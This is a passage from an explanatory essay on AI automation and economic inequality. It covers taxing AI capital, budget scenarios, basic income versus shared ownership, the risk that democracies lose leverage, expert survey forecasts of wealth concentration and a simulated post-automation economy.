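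AI systems that reinvest everything would create the same problem in a more extreme form. AI-run companies might also report little profit to tax, according to Brookings' *Future tax policy*. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI systems' capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which they put at around 4%. If the capital would otherwise grow by 20% a year, a 4% tax lets it grow by 16%. A 10% tax raises more at first, but within 18 years the 4% tax raises more each year because it has left much more capital to tax.

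Before that stage, they advise against taxing robots or computing power, because this would discourage firms from investing. A tax on the AI services that consumers buy would work like an ordinary sales tax. Several American proposals don't distinguish between the two. Fortune (2026) reports that the billionaires John Arnold and Mark Cuban have floated taxes on computing power and on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process.

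### What AI could do to the US budget

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) uses four scenarios to estimate how AI might affect US federal debt over 30 years if tax and spending policies stay as they are. It starts from a Congressional Budget Office forecast in which debt rises from 101% of output to 175%. It doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

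| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136% of output |
| Unequal gains | 0.5 points | None | Highest-income fifth | 126% |
| Unequal gains and job losses | 0.5 points | 2% | Highest-income fifth | 126% |
| Gains to capital | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the highest-income fifth | 126% |

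AI slows the rise in debt in every scenario but doesn't stop it. Most of the improvement in the first scenario comes from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. For example, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices, not wages. Dynan and colleagues suspect that much of this improvement wouldn't happen, because Congress has kept many kinds of spending roughly stable relative to output for decades.

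Unequal gains reduce debt further because people with high incomes pay higher tax rates. But in the last scenario, debt falls no further even though the extra growth is twice as large, because the government collects only about 15% of the extra capital income, compared with an average rate of 26% on the highest-income fifth. If it collected 26%, debt would end at about 81% of output. Under the present tax code, the government would therefore collect the least from each extra dollar in the scenario where workers needed the most help.

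Even that scenario is far from full automation. If workers receive 60% of income at the start, they still receive about 44% after 30 years.

The policy choices also differ between scenarios. If everyone gains, Congress mainly has to decide whether benefits and public services should keep up with incomes. If only the highest-income fifth gains, Congress could expand benefits or offer free services such as preschool. Job losses would be a further reason for longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. An earlier US program for older workers displaced by trade replaced half of the lost pay for up to two years, so a worker who went from $50,000 to $40,000 could receive $5,000 a year. In the last scenario, Dynan and colleagues also consider public jobs, earlier retirement, a basic income, higher taxes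 on capital and public ownership of businesses.

They warn that waiting for clear evidence could make some of these policies impossible, because the owners who gained would have more power to block them. Congress could instead start small programs now, or pass laws that take effect automatically if, say, capital's share of income rises above a set level. *AI Deceleration or Acceleration by Taxation* (TaxProf Blog, 2026) proposes a national sales tax on AI use. The tax rate would depend on how much unemployment AI causes, and a negative rate would be a subsidy. This would require an official estimate of how many jobs AI had eliminated, and economists can't yet agree on that number.

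### Cash payments or shares

A basic income of $15,000 a year for every American would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defense and interest. In the June 2026 discussion with Patel, Imas worried more about power than about the cost. People now have labor to sell, but if they lived on government checks, they would depend on whoever was in office for their basic needs. Imas thinks people would be more secure if they owned shares, as they would under proposals for "universal basic capital".

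Alaska shows that this concern is realistic. The state has invested part of its oil revenue in a public fund since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend from it since 1982. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, the governor vetoed about half of the payment, cutting it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022 per person. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that legislators and the governor could decide the amount each year. Alaskans have no individual shares in the fund that they could sell or defend in court. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* supports an AI tax that would pay into a fund legally required to make public distributions. That would be safer than a yearly decision, but a legislature could still change the law.

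Someone also has to choose which shares people get. Patel asked what would happen if the government handed out shares in Anthropic and an unknown robotics company ended up with all the profits. A broad index fund would avoid that mistake but would miss companies that are still private. A public fund could invest in those too, though Dynan and colleagues expect this to be complicated and to produce some prominent losses. Trammell pointed out that the government could raise money with a broad tax, buy shares on the market and give them away, so it wouldn't need to take shares from any particular company.

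Shares also take time to become useful. At a 5% return, an income of $15,000 requires $300,000 of capital per person, or about $102 trillion for the whole country, which is more than half of everything American households own. At a 20% return, $75,000 per person would be enough. Replacing wages through universal ownership would therefore be expensive now but much cheaper if automation raised returns. Cash payments can start immediately. Imas expects countries to end up with a mixture of policies.

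Existing ownership programs are small. A US law of July 2025 provides a $1,000 investment account, called a Trump Account, for every American child born from 2025 through 2028. The accounts hold funds that track US stocks, and children can't withdraw the money before they turn 18. Over 18 years, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 at a 7% return a year, or about $112,000 at 30%. Families can add up to $5,000 a year, which at 7% would give a child about $170,000 more by age 18. The accounts could therefore widen the gap between children whose parents have money to save and those whose parents don't.

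The federal government has also moved toward owning stakes in companies itself. In February 2025, President Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, and that August the government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Such a stake gives citizens no shares of their own, so they benefit only if the government spends the returns on them.

### Why voters might demand more

In a democracy, falling wages should increase support for redistribution. Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard gave the standard explanation in 1981. If the average income is $100,000 and the typical voter earns $70,000, a 10% income tax on everyone, shared out equally, gives the typical voter $10,000 and costs them $7,000. If automation then raises the average to $200,000 but cuts the typical voter's income to $10,000, the same tax gives them $20,000 and costs them $1,000. Their net gain rises from $3,000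 to $19,000.

Trammell and Patel add that governments would no longer need to encourage hard work and new businesses by letting people keep a large share of what they earn. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than pay. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with them about much else, also expects massive redistribution if voters keep control.

How quickly jobs disappear could affect what voters do. Imas cited the political scientist Andy Hall's argument that a rise in unemployment of just two percentage points can transform politics. Governments spent heavily within weeks of the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. But if people slowly move into worse jobs, as many telephone operators did, it may never feel like an emergency. Imas thinks this could be one of the worst outcomes.

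### Why voters might lose their leverage

All of this assumes that votes keep their power. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* that elites gave ordinary people the vote largely to prevent revolutions. Promising higher spending wasn't enough, because elites could break the promise once the protests ended. Industry had also brought together large numbers of workers, who could organize and whose labor employers needed.

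Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, used similar reasoning in 2021 to question whether democracy would survive automation. If machines do the work and serve as police and soldiers, a government can ignore strikes and protests. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the resulting danger the "intelligence curse". They expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to invest less in people, just as some oil-rich governments neglect their citizens.

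Trammell and Patel reply that the ability to do great damage also gives people power, and that AI might spread this ability more widely, for instance by making biological weapons easier to build. They hope people could design a system that gives ordinary citizens enough power to get a say but not enough to cause a catastrophe. They compare this to people going to the gym once work no longer keeps them fit. This is the weakest part of their case, because people can exercise without anyone's permission, but a government with automated surveillance would have the means and a good reason to take dangerous weapons away from its citizens.

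### Evidence from oil states

Governments with large oil revenues need less from their citizens, so they offer a partial test of the intelligence curse. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic than otherwise similar countries. Oil money let their governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that countries with oil may differ from others in many ways that also affect democracy. They followed the same countries over long periods, some back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took control of oil profits that had mostly gone to foreign companies. That timing fits the intelligence curse, which concerns governments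 that no longer need taxpayers. But it leaves far fewer decades of evidence, and the dispute isn't settled.

Norway is the usual counterexample. It was already a stable democracy with strong unions when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969, and it has kept its democracy and generous public services. This is good evidence that institutions can survive a sudden source of wealth. However, most Norwegian adults have jobs, and the government still taxes their pay and depends on their work, so Norway can't show what would happen to a democracy that no longer needed workers.

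The Gulf monarchies are closer to that situation. Qatar gives its citizens free health care, well-paid government jobs and freedom from income tax, though they can't vote their rulers out. So a government can be generous to people whose taxes it doesn't need. But nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work and receive few of these benefits. Fear of unrest also seems to encourage governments to share wealth. As uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of new spending on housing, jobs and benefits. A ruler with a reliable robotic army would have less reason to fear an uprising.

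### Whether past inequality led to redistribution

Democracies haven't reliably responded to inequality as Meltzer and Richard's model predicts. In a 2015 study, Acemoglu, Robinson and two coauthors found that countries collected more tax after becoming democratic, but found no consistent fall in inequality. For their 2016 book *Taxing the Rich*, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied 20 countries over two centuries. They found that the largest tax increases on the rich came with the world wars, when governments drafted millions of men and voters thought the rich should contribute too. The top US income tax rate, for example, rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Neither high inequality nor the spread of voting rights explained the largest increases.

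Recent American policy has both increased and reduced redistribution. Dynan and colleagues note that Congress expanded health coverage and tax credits for people with low incomes, but also passed large tax cuts in 2017 and 2025 and large benefit cuts in 2025. If Auten and Splinter are right, taxes and transfers have still offset most of the rise in income inequality since the 1970s, though not the growing concentration of wealth.

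This history suggests that governments are more likely to keep people out of poverty than to equalize ownership. Preventing poverty would also require much less political will in a rich automated economy, since a tax of a few percent could pay for it. A large transfer of capital would threaten the most powerful people in the country. Wars fought with mass armies once helped governments tax the rich, but future wars might not require such armies.

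### Steering technology toward workers

Acemoglu would rather keep people's work valuable, which would preserve their wages and their leverage. With David Autor and Simon Johnson, he argued in 2026 for "pro-worker" AI that makes people better at their jobs and creates new tasks for them. Software could, for example, let a nurse do work that now requires a doctor. Governments could fund research on this kind of AI and stop favoring machines in the tax code. The tax on new equipment is about 6% of what it earns, according to the Congressional Budget Office figures that Dynan and colleagues use, while payroll taxes alone add roughly 15% to the cost of employing someone.

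Changing taxes alone would help only a little. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the best mix of taxes on labor and capital would raise American employment by about 4% and the labor share by 0.8 percentage points. The labor share in business has fallen more than four times as much since 2017.

Trammell and Patel call it "hopeless" to try to preserve labor's place permanently this way. Suppose a worker earns $60,000 a year and a machine that does the job equally well costs $50,000. A $10,000 subsidy would keep the worker employed. If the machine's cost halves every two years, the necessary subsidy rises to $35,000 after two years and $47,500 after four. By then most of the worker's pay is a government transfer, which needs the same political support as any other transfer. Work that buyers want a person to do would survive without the subsidy or any steering.

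Steering technology is more promising as a way to gain time. While employers still need workers, workers can strike, save part of their wages and vote for a share of the capital that might later replace them.

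## What economists and forecasters expect

Workers can use that time only if machines don't replace them first, and specialists disagree about how soon that could happen. Most expect wealth to become more concentrated, but few expect a drastic change unless AI advances very quickly.

The best evidence comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, including Trammell, 2026). From October 2025 to February 2026, its survey collected forecasts about the US economy from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public.

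### Three scenarios for 2030

Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

| Scenario | Freelance software work | Robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the jobs that take an expert a day | Unload dishwashers in some homes, slowly | 38.6% |
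| Moderate | Almost all jobs that take up to five days | Do the same as fast as most people, in any US home | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Better than any human freelancer | Clean up and fix the plumbing in any home in the world, faster than most people | 14.0% |

In the rapid scenario, AI also does years of research in days, weeks or months and matches highly competent chief executives at running companies. AI experts put the chance of this scenario at 16.1%, the public at 18.1% and superforecasters at 12.6%. Half of the economists gave it 10% or less.

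An economy that used all these abilities would be close to full automation. But the scenarios describe only what AI can do, and Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or technical problems could delay its use.

### Forecasts for wealth

The richest tenth of American households held 71.2% of wealth in 2023, according to the data series used in the survey. That series differs slightly from the Federal Reserve's, so the changes below are more informative than the exact levels. The table gives each group's median forecast. In the rapid scenario for 2050, a typical respondent saw a 10% chance that the share would be below the range in the last column and a 10% chance that it would be above it.

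| Group | 2030, overall | 2050, overall | 2030, rapid scenario | 2050, rapid scenario | Range for 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 70–85% |
| AI experts | 72.9% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.1% | 70–90% |
| Superforecasters | 72.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 75.0% | 65–85% |
| Public | 72.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 73–85% |

Every group expects the richest tenth's share of wealth to rise, but by only about four percentage points in 27 years. In the rapid scenario, economists expect it to rise by about nine points, to about 80%, while superforecasters expect hardly more of a rise than in their overall forecast. The richest tenth last held 80% in 1939, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey. At that share, the average household in the top tenth would be 36 times as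 rich as the average household in the rest of the population, compared with 22 times in 2023.

That is a large increase, but much smaller than Trammell and Patel predict. If all income came from capital and everyone earned the same return, their illustrative income Gini of 0.95 would require the richest tenth to own at least 87.5% of wealth. That share is above the economists' range for 2050 but within the AI experts' range. Trammell and Patel are also describing a more distant future, in which capital has had time to accumulate without workers.

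The survey doesn't measure exactly how much inequality respondents expected without new policies, because their forecasts could include any new redistribution they thought likely. Many expected governments to respond to rapid automation with wealth taxes or a basic income. Their forecasts would presumably have been higher if Karger and colleagues had told them to assume no new policies.

Economists expect typical households to gain too. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast for the middle household's income in 2050 is $100,000 in 2023 prices, up from $80,610 in 2023, compared with about $93,200 in their overall forecast. Rapid progress would therefore add about 7% to the middle household's income, but 25% to the economy. AI experts expect the middle household to earn slightly less in the rapid scenario than overall.

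### Why the forecasts change so little

Economists' forecasts for work explain much of their caution about wealth. In the rapid scenario, they expect the labor share in the business sector to fall from 55.5% at the start of 2025 to 52% in 2030 and 45% in 2050. AI experts expect 40% in 2050, and a quarter of them expect 30% or less. Economists expect 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62.6%. They attribute roughly half of that decline, or about ten million jobs, to AI.

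These figures imply that workers will still receive almost half of business income 20 years after machines can do nearly everything as cheaply as people. The economists' main reason is that new technology spreads slowly. They note that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that energy, chips and data centers are in short supply. Such delays are plausible for a few years but harder to defend over 20, because firms that kept paying people more than machines cost would be at a disadvantage to competitors that didn't.

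Some respondents may not have taken the rapid scenario literally. Those who departed from it usually assumed software would advance faster than robots, leaving a lot of physical work for people. Karger and colleagues also suspect that respondents stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently beside each question.

Economists' overall forecast for the labor share already looks too high. They expected it to be 54.3% at the start of 2030, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026. The two figures may not be exactly comparable, since the survey's series combines two sources, and inflation explains part of the recent fall. Even so, the share is closer to the forecast for the rapid scenario than to the overall one.

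The sample also has limits. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group they had recruited for being well known. The economists were younger and more often European than the people invited, although adjusting for experience and location made little difference. Superforecasters earned their records mostly on geopolitical questions, so those records are weak evidence that they can forecast the distribution of wealth in 2050.

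### What the experts disagree about

Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how good AI will get. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing up the variation in the economists' forecasts:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

They then split each part into economists' own uncertainty and their disagreement with one another. For the richest tenth's share of wealth in 2050, the results are:

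| Source of variation | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about wealth within a scenario | 79.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about wealth within a scenario | 19.0% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 1.8% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.1% |

Most of the variation therefore comes from each economist's own stated uncertainty. Their disagreements with one another are almost entirely about what happens to wealth at a given level of AI, contrary to Cunningham's view.

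This result is weaker for 2050 than for 2030, because the scenarios specify what AI can do only up to 2030. Two economists who imagine the same AI in 2030 could expect very different progress over the following 20 years, and the calculation would count that difference as disagreement about economics.

Forecasts of growth vary even more outside the survey. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) cites published estimates that AI will add anywhere from 0.1% to 30% to yearly growth over the next decade. Economists in the survey expect total growth of only 3.5% a year around 2050, even in the rapid scenario. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists and AI optimists to economists' belief that bottlenecks seriously limit growth. The same belief would lead economists to expect a higher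 labor share, and so less inequality, than Trammell and Patel do.

Economists have nevertheless become more worried about jobs. Most still see little evidence of disruption but have begun to take the possibility seriously, according to the New York Times correspondent Ben Casselman (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). In July 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson helped organize a statement calling for AI that complements workers and benefits "the many, not just the few". Fortune (2026) reported that Daron Acemoglu signed it, although Brynjolfsson had been puzzled by many of Acemoglu's projections about AI and productivity. Economists who disagree about how large the gains will be can evidently still agree that the gains might go to a few people.

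### What AI could already do by late 2026

AI improved a great deal during and after the survey. When the survey began in October 2025, the best agent could do 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index at least as well as a professional, according to Mazeika and colleagues. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. In July, the programmer Jarred Sumner described how Claude had translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. The work would have taken a person far more than five days, but the moderate scenario requires AI to do almost all such jobs.

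In mathematics, AI has moved closer to the rapid scenario. Andreas Maier reported that in November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of exactly how the work needed to multiply large matrices grows with their size, a question researchers had worked on for decades. But the same month, the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Progress in software and mathematics also doesn't show that robots will soon be able to fix a sink in any home.

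With four years left, AI seems to have reached or passed the slow scenario in software. The 38.6% probability for that scenario therefore looks too high, unless robots lag badly enough to outweigh everything else. In another panel, surveyed in February and early March 2026, the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the earlier panel. New information may not be the only reason for the increase, because the panels had different members.

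Changing only the probabilities of the three scenarios would hardly change the forecast for wealth inequality. Economists' median forecasts for the richest tenth's share of wealth in 2050 are 73.1% in the slow scenario, 75.0% in the moderate one and 80.0% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the economists' average probabilities gives 75.0%. Weights of 10% for slow, 50% for moderate and 40% for rapid would give 76.8%. Someone who expects much more inequality than that has to disagree with the economists about how very capable AI would affect the economy, not just about how soon it will arrive.

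### Retraining, basic income and guaranteed jobs

Karger and colleagues also asked whether the United States should adopt six policies. Economists strongly preferred limited help for people who lose their jobs.

| Policy | Economists in favor | Economists opposed | Public in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $25,000 a year for retraining, for two years | 71.8% | 19.9% | 78.5% |
| $1,000 a month for every adult | 37.4% | 38.2% | 47.9% |
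| A federal job at $15 an hour or more for anyone who wants one | 13.7% | 56.8% | 57.1% |

Economists expected the basic income to reduce the share of adults in the labor force two percentage points by 2030, and many disliked the 15% sales tax that would pay for it. They expected the job guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy, but they opposed it most. They must therefore have opposed it for reasons other than its effect on participation.

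These answers don't show what economists would want under full automation, because the question about support didn't specify a scenario. Several respondents doubted that retraining could keep up with rapid progress, and some thought a basic income would become inevitable. None of the six policies would give people shares or tax large fortunes, so the survey doesn't show whether economists would support spreading ownership of capital more widely.

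### How AI could widen or narrow inequality

In the July 2026 speech in which he declined to make a forecast, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr explained how AI could increase inequality. Companies with more data and computing power can build better models and use them to develop the next ones. Barr thinks this could give the leading AI companies an unprecedented advantage. Firms and workers who could afford only basic models would then fall further behind those with the best ones.

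In Barr's more hopeful scenario, AI gives people tutoring, coaching and programming help that used to require money or connections. An earlier technology, the spreadsheet, took over the simpler parts of accounting and made accountants more productive. AI could also help people with a good idea but no training in finance start a business, and it could create new occupations. Barr's example of a new occupation, the social media influencer, is less convincing because he cites an estimate of 12 million full-time influencers in the United States, which would be about one in 14 employed Americans.

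Most of the ways AI narrows inequality in this scenario work by changing pay. Only one, making it easier to start a business, would directly help people without capital acquire some, but Trammell and Patel expect AI to replace founders too.

### A simulated economy

Leonard Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, tested some of these possibilities in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*. The June 2026 model follows 2,000 households for 600 periods while machines' share of tasks rises from 50% to about 95%. Capital and labor are gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.6. People spend 85% of their income from work but 35% of their income from capital. Some households persistently earn higher returns than others, so wealth concentrates through the same kind of random growth as in Moll, Rachel and Restrepo's model.

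Without taxes, the wealth Gini ends at about 0.63. An income tax that pays for a basic income lowers it only to 0.58, whereas a yearly wealth tax of 1% lowers it to 0.19 and one of 2% to about 0.15. Wossnig treats the effect of the wealth tax as an upper limit, because the government in the model can take shares as payment without lowering their price and gradually becomes the majority owner of the country's capital.

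A wealth Gini of 0.63 is a poor forecast for the United States, where it is already about 0.8. In the model, near-complete automation barely raises the Gini from its starting value of about 0.6, because wealth concentration depends mainly on how much returns differ between households, and Wossnig assumes that automation doesn't affect those differences.

| Standard deviation of returns across households | Wealth Gini | Top 1%'s share of wealth |
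|---|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 0.44 | 12% |
| 5 percentage points | 0.63 | 24% |
| 7 percentage points | 0.75 | 39% |

If automation moved a country from the second row to the third, for instance because only some households could invest in the most profitable AI companies, inequality would rise a lot. In these simulations, the Gini depends much less on how strongly rich people respond to a wealth tax, though Wossnig estimated that effect imprecisely.

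A second version of the model adds the profits of companies that own AI systems, which Wossnig sets at about 13% of national output. If the owners live in the country, the wealth Gini ends at about 0.60. If they live abroad and the government doesn't tax these profits, it ends at about 0.54, but foreigners come to own roughly 70% of the country's capital. A country that imported its AI could therefore look more equal in its own statistics because the people getting richest lived elsewhere. The 70% could be too high, because foreign owners can spend their profits only on the country's assets, not on its goods. It could also be too low, because the profits stay at a roughly constant share of output. Wossnig thinks they are more likely to grow as automation spreads, in which case foreigners could come to own almost all of the capital.
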